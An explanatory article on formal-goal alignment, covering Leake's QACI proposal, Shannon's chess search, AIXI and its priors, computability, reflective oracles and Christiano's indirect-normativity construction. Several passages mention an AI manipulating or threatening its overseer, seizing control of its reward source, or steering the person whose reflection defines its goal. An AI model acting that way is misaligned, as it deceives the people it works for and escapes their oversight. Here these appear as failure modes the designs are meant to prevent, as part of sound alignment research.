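# Specifying a goal for an unlimited optimiser and building a limited AI that approximates it

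## What the proposal is and where it comes from

Formal-goal alignment is a proposal within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to. It sets out two steps for building a safe AI that is powerful enough to reshape the world and improve its own design. First, researchers write a goal in pure mathematics, such that an optimiser with unlimited computing power would act desirably if it pursued that goal. Second, they build an AI that runs on a real computer and approximates that optimiser closely enough to act satisfactorily. Nobody has completed either step. The proposal borrows from decision theory, the theory of computation and the early history of computer chess.

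### Goals, optimisers and oracles

A goal, in the sense that matters here, is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, for instance a number between 0 and 1. An optimiser is a system that chooses actions by how well they score. Since an action may lead to several outcomes, the optimiser multiplies the score of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

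Here V(a) is the value of action a, the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the score of that outcome. Suppose one action is certain to lead to an outcome with a score of 0.6, while another is equally likely to lead to a score of 0.9 or 0. The second action has a value of 0.45, so the optimiser takes the first.

An ideal optimiser always takes the action with the highest value, however much computation that requires. A goal is formal when it is written entirely in mathematics, including its description of the outcomes, so what counts as achieving it doesn't depend on how an AI interprets a word such as "happiness".

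"Whatever computation that needs" can mean two things. In the milder version, the optimiser runs an ordinary program and has as much time and memory as the program requires. In the stronger version, it can also answer questions that no program can answer. The standard example is the halting problem: Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Theorists who want to reason about an agent that knows such things equip it with an oracle, an idealised device that returns the correct answer to a mathematical question at no cost. (People who work on AI safety also use "oracle" for an AI product that answers questions, which is something else.)

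An agent with an oracle would know everything that follows from its observations and assumptions, but it might still not know whether it will rain tomorrow, because an oracle does not supply evidence. A bounded agent is even worse off, because it runs on a physical machine and has to act before it has worked everything out.

### Chess as the model case

Chess illustrates the gap between an ideal player and one that can run. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, started from perfect play. He observed that chess has no element of chance during play, that both players see the whole board, and that the rules end every game after a finite number of moves. A machine could therefore list all its possible moves, then all the replies to each, and so on to the end of every line of play. It would mark each final position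 as a win, a draw or a loss, then work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best continuation, to find the correct move in any position. Shannon remarked that two players with this power would never need to play, because they would look at the board and one would resign or offer a draw.

No computer can carry out the procedure. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities, and a game of about 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This is a very loose lower bound, since the division gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. A dictionary with the right move for every position is also impractical, because it would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

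Shannon's practical program looks a few moves ahead, stops, and applies a rough scoring rule to the positions it reaches. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3 and a pawn 1. The rule subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and gives the king 200 points so that checkmate outweighs everything else. The program subtracts the opponent's total from its own. It then picks the move that gives it the best score if the opponent makes the most damaging reply. Searching three moves for each side is slow but possible. It takes about 10⁹ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at one evaluation per microsecond, a speed that Shannon considered very optimistic.

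This limited player needs a scoring rule, which the perfect player does not, and nobody can derive that rule from the rules of chess. Shannon took it from the accumulated experience of players, and he granted that such principles hold only statistically and that each probably has counterexamples. The score can also mislead if the calculation stops in the middle of an exchange. If White captures a queen and the calculation stops there, White is scored as nine points ahead, although Black is about to take White's queen in return. Shannon therefore proposed scoring only quiet positions, in which no exchange is under way, and following forcing lines of play further than others.

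IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. In between, hardware became faster, and programmers also found new methods. One was alpha-beta pruning, in which the program abandons a line of play once that line is certain to be no better than one already examined. This lets the program find an equally good move with far less computation.

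How much an agent loses by being bounded depends on the problem. In the game of Nim, where players remove matches from piles, a short calculation with binary numbers determines who is winning. Engineers had built a machine that played Nim perfectly before Shannon wrote about chess. No such shortcut is known for chess, and it would be surprising if acting well in the world had one.

Chess is also too easy a model in one important respect. Shannon chose it partly because the legal moves and the ultimate aim, checkmate, are both sharply defined. The rules already defined perfect play, so he could start with how to approximate it. For an AI that acts in the world, researchers would first have to specify the goal themselves.

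### The proposal as Leake stated it

Tamsin Leake set out the two-step form of the proposal in May 2023, in the research plan for Orthogonal. She had recently founded the organisation to work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. In the founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, she presented its work as the research to be done in the time gained if other AI organisations held back their own systems.

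The plan is to specify a goal that would lead a "computationally unbounded mathematical oracle" to take desirable actions. Researchers would then design a computationally bounded AI that is "good enough to take satisfactory actions". Orthogonal's candidate for the goal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake requires the unlimited optimiser's actions to be desirable, but the real AI's need only be satisfactory, and she does not specify how large the gap between the two may be.

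Leake insists on mathematics because, she argues, an AI's ontology, the categories it uses to describe the world, breaks and reshapes as the AI learns. If researchers found a concept such as "human wellbeing" inside an AI's model of the world and directed the AI at it, the concept could lose its meaning when the ontology changed. Chemists of the eighteenth century, for example, explained heat as a fluid called caloric. An instruction to keep the caloric inside a house would have lost its definite meaning once physicists concluded that the fluid did not exist. A mathematical expression is not exposed to this problem in the same way, because the largest prime factor of a given number stays the same whatever an AI comes to believe about physics.

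Leake goes further and claims that no other kind of design would let people stay confident in an AI's actions once it is out of their control and improving itself without limit. The argument about ontologies does not establish this, because it counts only against designs that point an AI at concepts inside its own model, and Leake does not go through the other alternatives. A mathematical goal also defines only what counts as success. It cannot ensure that the expression refers to what its writers had in mind, or that the AI keeps pursuing it. The claim also assumes that an AI has to leave human control and improve itself enormously to save the world, which many people would reject. Someone who expects more modest systems to be sufficient has less need of the proposal. Leake wrote that the proposal might save fewer than one in ten possible futures, but that it was still the best plan available.

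Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, whose characters come from an anime series, answers the objection that no real machine could evaluate such a goal. One character imagines a mathematical question that requires computing the whole universe from its simple initial state up to the present room, and then determining whether a boy in that room is more probably thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. Nobody could carry out the computation, yet anyone who understood the question could give a sensible answer. The goal may therefore demand an impossible amount of computation, while the AI makes "reasonable guesses" about the result. On this account, the goal's correct answer is mathematically fixed, and the uncertainty about what it is, which researchers call logical uncertainty, is in the AI rather than in the goal.

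The example makes it plausible that one can make useful guesses about an impossible computation. It is weaker evidence that those guesses would be good enough, because people find the question about the boy easy, and a goal meant to govern the future would raise many harder questions.

The general method is older than Orthogonal. In his essay *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a "methodology of unbounded analysis", in which researchers take one part of the alignment problem and look for a solution that would work with unlimited computing power before they look for one that can run in practice. His central example was chess. Christiano (2012) made an early attempt at the first step, specifying a goal, in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. To his knowledge, the goal he wrote out was the first precise one that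 would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

### Eventual and continuous alignment

Leake wants the goal to be "eventually aligned", meaning that there is some level of capability at or above which any system pursuing the goal brings about good outcomes, however capable it becomes. An AI is continuously aligned if it acts acceptably at every level of capability it passes through during its development.

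Eventual alignment is attractive because many safety methods may have the opposite weakness, keeping a system well behaved up to some level of capability but giving no assurance above it. This matters most if progress is abrupt. Some alignment researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities extend rapidly to new domains but its good behaviour does not. A goal that is right in the limit would still be right after such a turn. Whether one is likely is disputed. The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* presents the case for it by analogy with human evolution, then argues that the analogy is poor.

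Continuous alignment does not follow from eventual alignment, just as the limit of a sequence does not constrain its opening terms. In Shannon's scheme, for example, a chess program that counts material and looks only at its own next move will use its queen to capture a pawn defended by another pawn, because the count rises by one point, and it will miss the recapture that leaves it eight points down. Checkmate is the correct aim however far the program searches, and if it could search to the end of every game, it would never make a mistake.

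A chess program that loses its queen loses at most one game, but an AI acting in the world might be able to do irreversible harm before it can work out what its goal implies. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024), an essay defending goals that nobody can compute. The reader asked how anyone could make sure that an AI avoids catastrophic mistakes while it does not yet fully understand the values it has been given, and is still confident enough to do something useful.

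The essayist replied that this is largely a human failing. Evolution made people clever and overconfident, whereas an AI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) would probably be much more rational for its level of intelligence. The essayist was 60 per cent confident of this, but would not have relied on it with the fate of the universe at stake. The reader was unconvinced, and asked why AIs that learn social skills by dealing with one another would not pick up similar irrationalities.

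The difficulty would remain even if the AI were perfectly rational. It might recognise that it does not yet understand its goal and hold back, but only if holding back scored better than acting by its current guesses. The essayist suggested adding some version of a "Hippocratic principle", a safeguard against the AI doing harm, but did not work out how it would fit with QACI.

Leake answers that the builders must ensure that the system is already past c₀ when they launch it. They would then have to know roughly where c₀ lies, and the system would have to reach it during development without doing damage. They might also try to control the order in which the AI gains abilities, so that it understands its goal before it has much power to act. Either way, the agent's designers must solve the problem, and they can't do so by improving the goal.

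### What a builder has to show

In the dialogue, Leake treats the goal and the agent as separate problems. The researcher solves each one assuming the other is solved, and the two solutions then work together. This division of labour is sensible, but the solutions fit only if each provides what the other assumes. Suppose the highest-scoring action under some goal is excellent, but another action that scores almost as high is a disaster. The goal passes a test that assumes an error-free optimiser, but an agent that guesses may choose the disaster while losing only a little of the available score.

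A builder who follows the proposal has to show that the goal is right for the ideal optimiser, meaning that the action that scores highest is one people would have reason to want. The builder must also show that the bounded agent comes close enough to the ideal optimiser at every stage at which the agent can act, on a measure of closeness under which a small shortfall is harmless. There must be good reason to believe both before anyone runs the system. Shannon expected to settle the weights in his scoring rule by experiment over many games, but the builders of an AI that improves itself may not be able to correct their first serious error.

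## Defining the ideal optimiser

Leake's plan relies on what an optimiser with unlimited computing power would do, which isn't definite until someone defines the optimiser. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited computing power is enough for chess, but not for driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to state precisely.

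"Ideal" can also mean several things. The page *Ideal agent* by Dovetail, a group that studies the structure of agents, mentions the ideal computable agent, the ideal agent among those that run reasonably fast, and the agent that does best given a simplified model of the world. It adds that an uncomputable ideal may have no best computable approximation, just as there is no largest fraction below π. If so, a builder has to decide what is close enough.

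### What a definition has to settle

The optimiser needs a prior, which assigns a starting probability to each way the world might be. No amount of computing power can determine these probabilities.

The ideal optimiser also needs a rule for what would follow from each action, and decision theorists disagree about the right one. Suppose an AI plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory treats the copy's choice as fixed, since the AI cannot affect it, and recommends defecting, which earns more points whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theory treats the AI's own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, and recommends cooperating. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defends cooperation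 in this case. More computing power would not end the dispute, because both sides agree on all the facts of the game.

Hutter gave his agent a finite lifetime mainly because total reward over an unlimited future may have no definite value. One reward a day for ever and two a day for ever both add up to infinity, so the totals give no reason to prefer the second. Theorists often discount later rewards instead, which keeps the total finite but makes the distant future count for very little.

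The score could apply to a reward signal, to the history of the world or to the agent's actions. A reward signal is the easiest to define, since it reaches the agent as a number. But an agent that maximises the number has a reason to take control of whatever produces it. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) says such an agent might manipulate or threaten its teacher. A score for world histories is closer to what people care about, but someone has to describe whole worlds mathematically and say which are better.

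In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, Christiano suggests scoring each action by how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The definition then needs no decision theory or set of beliefs, because the reflection can settle both. Christiano argues that the process need only be as wise as the AI, since a benefit that the AI cannot foresee will not affect its choice anyway. He grants that a real AI probably won't score every possible action in turn, and he does not know whether scoring actions would organise such a system as well as scoring worlds would. The difficult choices also remain within the reflection, because whoever writes that process in mathematics has to give it some way to work out what each action would lead to.

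### AIXI

Hutter introduced an agent called AIXI in 2000 that makes nearly all of these choices explicit. It acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. It chooses the action for cycle k by this rule, in which the brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

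- k is the current cycle, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward of cycle k.
- q is a program that represents one possible world.
- U is the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. (In the formula for expected value given earlier, U stood for the score.) U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the output when the machine runs q with the agent's actions as input.
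- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The weight of a program is 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves it.
- The last Σ adds the weights of all programs that would produce exactly this sequence of observations and rewards, including those the agent has already received.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each earlier Σ adds up the results for every observation and reward that might come in that cycle.
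- Each "max" takes the value of the best action in a later cycle, and "arg max" returns the best action itself.

The alternation of "max" and Σ resembles Shannon's chess search, except that AIXI takes a weighted average over all the world's possible responses instead of assuming the most damaging one. AIXI learns by dropping every program whose output conflicts with what it has seen. The weights need not add to 1, because dividing them all by the same total would not change which action scores highest.

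This way of weighting programs, called the universal prior, comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It keeps every computable hypothesis that fits the evidence and gives simpler ones more weight. A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin once for each bit.

Suppose only two programs still fit the evidence and the agent has one action left. The program for World 1 is 3 bits long and the program for World 2 is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 1 in World 1 and nothing in World 2. Action B gives a reward of 5 in World 2 and nothing in World 1.

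value of A = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
value of B = 0.2 × 5 = 1.0

AIXI takes B. With the same worlds, payoffs and evidence but a different reference machine, the programs for World 1 and World 2 might be 2 and 6 bits long. The probabilities would then be about 0.94 and 0.06, A would be worth 0.94 and B only 0.29, and AIXI would take A. AIXI takes B only if World 2 has a probability above one sixth, which requires its program to be at most two bits longer than the program for World 1.

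AIXI as Hutter wrote it pursues reward, and changing it to pursue a goal about the world takes more than putting a new score in the square brackets. The total reward can stand outside the last sum because it is part of what the agent observes. A goal about things that the agent does not observe needs a score S for what happens inside each program, and this score has to go inside the sum:

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × S(q, a₁…aₘ)

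Someone then has to write S so that it picks out whatever the goal is about from the workings of an arbitrary program.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The choice of reference machine matters little for prediction. One machine can simulate another by running a translation program of fixed length, so the length of the shortest description of anything differs between them by at most a constant. Switching machines also changes the number of mistakes Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant.

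Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that acting differs from prediction because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor learns the right answer after every guess. If the agent's prior discourages an action, the agent may never learn that the prior was wrong.

The main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built from any computable policy, meaning a program that specifies an action for every situation. The policy might be to do nothing. The prior gives a weight of 1/2 to a world that behaves just like the usual mixture of worlds while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. The usual mixture gets a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

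If ε = 0.1, on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, the punishing world has a probability of about 0.91 and the usual mixture about 0.09. Departing from the policy is therefore worth at most 0.09, because it brings no reward in the punishing world. Following the policy is worth as much as it would be under the usual mixture alone, so the agent follows it as long as that value is more than 0.1. The agent also never gets evidence against the punishing world, since both hypotheses predict the same observations while it follows the policy. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Only a very short horizon prevents this in that task, since later punishment doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximises only its next reward.

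Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles. Every program on the altered machine begins with m bits that scramble the agent's m actions. Averaged over all possible scramblings, every course of action has the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

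Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but excluding them by a general rule is difficult. A rule that accepts only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, with a short translation program would still admit dogmatic machines with simple policies. With ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The program needed in the other direction grows with the length of the policy's description, but "do nothing" has a very short description. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine.

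The results also weakened the case for calling AIXI optimal. Hutter had proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy, because for any policy there is a computable world that rewards it and punishes its rival. An agent that explores more can approach the best achievable reward on average, whatever the reference machine, but only by taking actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where even the best action achieves little.

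This doesn't show that AIXI would behave dogmatically with a reference machine based on an ordinary programming language. It does mean that a proof that a goal is safe "for the ideal optimiser" must specify the reference machine or cover a range of machines. The proof must also account for hostile hypotheses in the prior, which describe worlds whose inhabitants try to influence the agent.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

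No computer can run AIXI, even with unlimited time and memory. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this for every reference machine in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. A second program could then simulate an environment that uses the first to predict each action, giving a reward of 0 while AIXI acts as predicted and 1 for ever after it does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight. As AIXI keeps receiving a reward of 0, it learns to expect almost no reward from acting as predicted. The expected value of doing something else is at least the weight of this environment, so AIXI would eventually do it. That contradicts the assumption that the first program computes AIXI's actions correctly.

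Some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to it, even though nobody can tell when an estimate is close. Leike and Hutter argued that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to be useful in guiding practical work.

Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable, but the later analysis found two obstacles. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, closer and closer estimates never confirm the tie. The agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Second, the original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in futures that continue for ever, and determining whether a program continues for ever is like solving the halting problem. Under this definition, even a near-optimal AIXI is not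 limit-computable on some reference machines.

Leike and Hutter therefore changed the rule so that rewards count even if the world later ends. This change makes a near-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon limit-computable. It also affects which actions the agent chooses. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues for ever with no further reward. Under the original rule, the agent chooses the second action.

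Most of the difficulty comes from learning rather than planning. If the agent knew which world it was in, and that world was certain to continue, a near-optimal agent would be computable. AIXI has to consider all programs, including those that stop producing output, and it cannot tell in advance which ones will stop.

Limit-computability is a weak assurance for someone who wants to approximate AIXI. A long enough computation would come close to the right action, but limit-computability gives no bound on how long that takes. A builder who stopped the program after a century could not know how wrong its current answer was.

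### An agent outside its own world

In AIXI's equation, actions enter each program from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. AIXI can consider worlds that end, which one might interpret as its own death, but not worlds in which something changes how it chooses its actions. A real AI, however, runs on chips that can overheat and that people, or the AI itself, can reprogram.

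AIXI's hypotheses cover, roughly, all computable worlds. AIXI itself is not computable, so they exclude any world that contains it or a second AIXI. Theorists say that such an agent lacks a "grain of truth", meaning that its prior gives no weight to the world it is in. The usual proof that its predictions will converge on the truth then doesn't apply.

An obvious repair is to let one program generate both the actions and the observations, and to apply the universal prior to the combined record. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. They proved that in a world where each reward copies the agent's last action, there are sequences of actions for which its predictions never settle on this pattern, which a person would notice at once. This is a worst-case result. No program could generate these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. The agent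 does learn every deterministic world if they rescale its predictions so that the probabilities for the next symbol add up to 1, but whether it also learns worlds with an element of chance is an open question.

Joint AIXI also follows a different decision rule. It treats its own actions as evidence about which program is running, so it reasons evidentially, like the player who cooperates with a copy. The choices in a definition are therefore not independent, since fixing the prior can change the decision theory.

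A more successful repair uses a reflective oracle, which answers whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than p, even if that program can consult the oracle itself. A program could be written to create a contradiction by querying the oracle about its own output and then outputting the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

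Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a reflective oracle to construct a version of AIXI that is part of the worlds it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this method, partly because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, so an ordinary program that makes random choices can approach the agent's behaviour. The one serious limitation they see is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

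Meulemans and colleagues extended this to agents that assign probabilities to "universes", programs that generate both an agent's actions and its observations. They adapted reflective oracles to these agents and proposed a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agents' shared method of prediction. A reflective oracle can assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt, while the new oracle leaves those programs out. But with the new oracle, all the agents must have the same prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan.

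With either oracle, the agents have a grain of truth and can predict themselves and one another consistently. The universal prior also favours universes that contain similar agents, because those universes have shorter descriptions. An agent therefore has some reason to expect others to choose as it does, even though no one added that assumption.

A bad prior can still mislead an agent that represents itself correctly. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for any set of deterministic policies, the agents can have beliefs that make each agent's policy seem best to it and that its observations never contradict. As with the dogmatic prior, an agent may wrongly expect any change of policy to be catastrophic, so it never makes one and never finds out that it is wrong. These agents also consult an oracle that nobody could build. They show that an idealised agent can model itself as part of an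 idealised world, but this doesn't establish that a computer can do so in the physical world.

### Telling a definition from a placeholder

Yudkowsky proposed testing whether someone has really defined an agent by asking whether they could write its program if they had an impossibly large computer. He illustrated this with an 1836 essay in which Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside. But Poe also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because one move does not necessarily follow from another as the steps of a calculation do. He lacked the idea of searching through all the possible moves, so he could not have written a chess program for any computer, however large.

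A specification may be incomplete if it uses a symbol in place of a definition. Yudkowsky imagined a philosopher who says the ideal chess program picks the move with the greatest "goodness", and writes goodness as a Greek letter. A programmer could write code to draw the board and read the opponent's moves, but would get stuck on calculating goodness.

The other warning sign is a residual term. Someone might define an action's value as its effect on the outside world plus a term for its effect on the agent's own hardware and processing, without giving any way to calculate the second term. That term contains the whole problem of an agent being part of its world, so the definition leaves the problem unsolved.

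AIXI passes the test for an agent that stands outside its world. It is uncomputable, but a programmer could write a program whose actions would approach those of a near-optimal AIXI if it ran long enough. When Yudkowsky described the test, he thought nobody had an equivalent of AIXI for an agent inside its world, which can take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head. Reflective oracles supply part of one by making it possible to write down how an agent predicts itself.

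The score must also be defined precisely enough to program. "How good someone would judge this action to be after ideal reflection" is only another name for goodness unless the definition specifies, with the same precision, who reflects and how.

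## Writing the goal

No one has defined a good life or a fair society precisely enough to program. A formal goal can still define such things indirectly, as whatever a person would conclude they are after a specified process of reflection. This approach is called indirect normativity. The mathematics describes the process, and human values enter through the person reflecting.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay on how to give an AI human values, compares such a definition to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That limit has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody will ever count the primes below it. The definition still fixes n exactly, and a mathematician can estimate n without counting.

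### Concepts that change

Leake wants the goal written in mathematics so that it keeps its meaning when an AI's concepts change. Some concepts are abandoned, as caloric was, but a concept that survives in a changed form can also cause trouble. Suppose researchers notice a pattern of activity inside an AI that appears whenever it considers whether people are healthy, and they make that pattern the AI's measure of success. After more training, the pattern may start responding to something else, such as how long people live.

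The difficulty grows when one AI builds another. Leake expects the first AI to take a single action, almost certainly building and launching a better AI. The new AI may contain nothing that corresponds to the old pattern, but the first AI can copy a mathematical expression into it symbol for symbol.

Roman Leventov, another AI safety researcher, objected that mathematics does not guarantee desirable action. He argued that any part of an AI's ontology could drift, including its understanding of mathematics, and that people still disagree about the foundations of the subject. He also thought that alignment has to be a continuing process, because the values and world models of people and AIs would diverge, so no fixed goal could stay aligned.

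Leventov is right that a formal goal need not be a good one. A goal that gives the highest score to the longest string of ones is formal, but nobody would want a powerful AI to pursue it. Leake does not claim otherwise, since she separately requires that an unlimited optimiser with the goal would act desirably. Mathematics only helps keep the goal the same once someone has chosen it.

His point about foundations is weaker. Mathematicians who disagree about which axioms to accept, or about whether infinite sets really exist, still agree on what a program prints if it stops after 17 steps. Goals that involve infinite sums over programs are more open to such disputes, but whoever writes them can choose the axioms and the formal language in advance. The AI might still misread the expression, but that would be a fault in the AI.

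The objection about drifting values is harder to answer. In comments on the Alignment Forum, Leake argues that people should not want their most fundamental values to change, and that most apparent changes in values are changes in how people pursue them. Someone who wants society to keep revising its institutions has a lasting value about how those revisions should happen. A permanent goal could protect that value and still let the institutions change. But Leake concedes that real people are confused about their values, do not clearly separate the fundamental ones from the rest, and do change. If a person has no stable fundamental values, a fixed goal preserves whatever the chosen process of reflection produces, and later generations may have no reason to accept it.

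### Christiano's construction

In April 2012 Christiano published a goal that defines a number through the reflection of one person. The first step is a mathematical definition of how that person thinks. One way to get it is to record what the person perceives and does, then take the simplest program that fits the record:

H = the shortest program p for which p(x₁) = y₁, p(x₂) = y₂, …, p(xₙ) = yₙ

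Here xᵢ is everything the person has perceived up to moment i, and yᵢ is what they do next. A list of the recorded responses would also satisfy these conditions. But if the record is much longer than a full description of the person's brain, a program that reproduces the person's thinking is shorter than the list. Unlike the list, the program gives responses to situations that never occurred.

The second step specifies a hypothetical setting, E, in which H can reflect on what is good for centuries, with the help of an immensely powerful computer. The third defines utility as the output of that process:

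U = E(H)

The AI is told to make U as large as possible, even though E and H are fixed programs and U is therefore a fixed number. The AI's actions still matter because the reflecting person can make U depend on them. The person might write a program that computes the history of the universe, finds the part in which the AI acts, and returns a high number if things go well there. Before the AI chooses, it does not know what U is, and better choices go with higher values of U. It therefore needs a decision theory that lets it treat its choice as evidence about U, much as the player in the earlier example treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do.

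The same link could let the AI influence the person's values. If the person tries to predict the AI before deciding what is good, the AI's predicted behaviour could affect the decision. One precaution is to start the process without any information about the AI and let the person add that information only after working out how to do so safely.

Christiano never considered this goal an adequate solution. He later wrote that it was unclear whether an AI capable of acquiring power could reason about such an abstract definition. He was also concerned that the definition depends on what hypothetical people would decide in circumstances very unlike real ones.

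*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that technical choices in the construction are really moral choices. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but the capacity to be hungry also helps them understand suffering, so there are reasons both to leave it out of the model and to keep it. Someone must also decide whose brain to use and how long to run the process. Fitting a model to recorded behaviour avoids some of these choices, since nobody has to decide by hand which parts of the brain affect moral judgement. But someone must still choose the person, and the designers of E must still decide whether H ever eats.

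### A question in a random file

Leake's QACI replaces the recorded brain with a place and time in the physical world, marked by a computer file. It defines the goal by what a person there would have done if the file had been different.

Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a random file of several gigabytes, and a trusted person, the user, reads it at once. The user has committed to work for about a week on any intelligible question the file contains and save an answer in a second file. In reality the file is random, so the user has nothing to answer. The goal mathematically defines the answer the user would have saved if the file had contained some other text. The week between the two files is the question-answer counterfactual interval that gives QACI its name.

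An AI that asked the user questions after its launch would have a reason to manipulate the user into giving whatever answer made its task easiest. In QACI the week comes before the launch, and the designers fix the opening question, so the AI has no conversation to manipulate.

The user would probably realise that the week was hypothetical. Leake and Julia Persson, who worked together on the formalisation at Orthogonal, suggest in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* that the opening question be "return a good scoring of actions", followed by zeros to fill the file. Those words have 32 characters, or 256 bits in a standard encoding, so the probability that a random file begins with them is one in 2²⁵⁶. A user who reads them can infer that the week is almost certainly hypothetical, unless someone has tampered with the file. A character in Leake's dialogue worries that this could drive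 the user mad. Another replies that people who understand the situation well enough would still act correctly, because a hypothetical person affects the real world by cooperating with whoever is considering them.

### Locating the file in a universe

The definition of QACI has to pick out this file without using words such as "computer" or "Earth". To do this, it covers every universe that can run on a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised quantum computer that can carry out any quantum algorithm. The machine's starting tape, α, encodes a universe's initial state and its laws. If a quantum algorithm can describe our physics, at least one tape produces our universe, so the writers of the goal don't need to know which laws are correct. Leake argues that this also works for a universe with real-valued quantities, because a program can approximate them to more and more digits.

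The definition gives less weight to later states of a universe. The weight of step n is proportional to 1/(n + 1)², so a state a million steps from the start gets a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹³. If each step had half the weight of the step before, the same state would get a weight of one divided by a number with more than 300,000 digits. Leake rejects this halving rule because it would give almost no weight to states that take a long computation to reach.

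The central operation searches a state of the world for a given file, which Leake and Persson call a "blob". It uses a program f, which splits the state into the file and everything else, and a program g, which rebuilds a state from everything else and a file of the same length.

Leake uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off, as an example of a simple universe. Suppose a world has six cells in the state 101100, and the third, fourth and fifth cells store the file 110. Then f returns the file 110 and the remainder 100. To replace the file with 001, g combines 001 with the same remainder and produces 100010. Applying f to this new world must return 001 and the unchanged remainder. The same must hold for all eight possible three-bit files, which rules out a program that always returns 110.

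Leake and Persson give each way of locating and replacing a file a weight. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

Loc(b, δ)(γ) = Σ K(f, g | ξ) × δ(ω) × 2⁻ⁿ × Sim(ω, γ(b′)) / [R(g) + R(f)]

- b is the file to find, and n is its length in bits.
- δ gives a weight to each state in which the file might be, for example all the states that could follow a certain event.
- γ is a way of replacing the file: given any file of length n, it returns the world with that file inserted.
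- The sum runs over pairs of programs f and g that produce γ, over states ω in which f finds b, and over all replacement files b′.
- K(f, g | ξ) is higher for simpler programs. ξ is information that several searches can share, such as how to read a laptop's memory from the positions of particles, so that the formula penalises its complexity only once.
- Sim(ω, γ(b′)) measures how much history the original state and the altered state have in common.
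- R(g) and R(f) are the numbers of steps that the two programs take to build the altered state and read it again.

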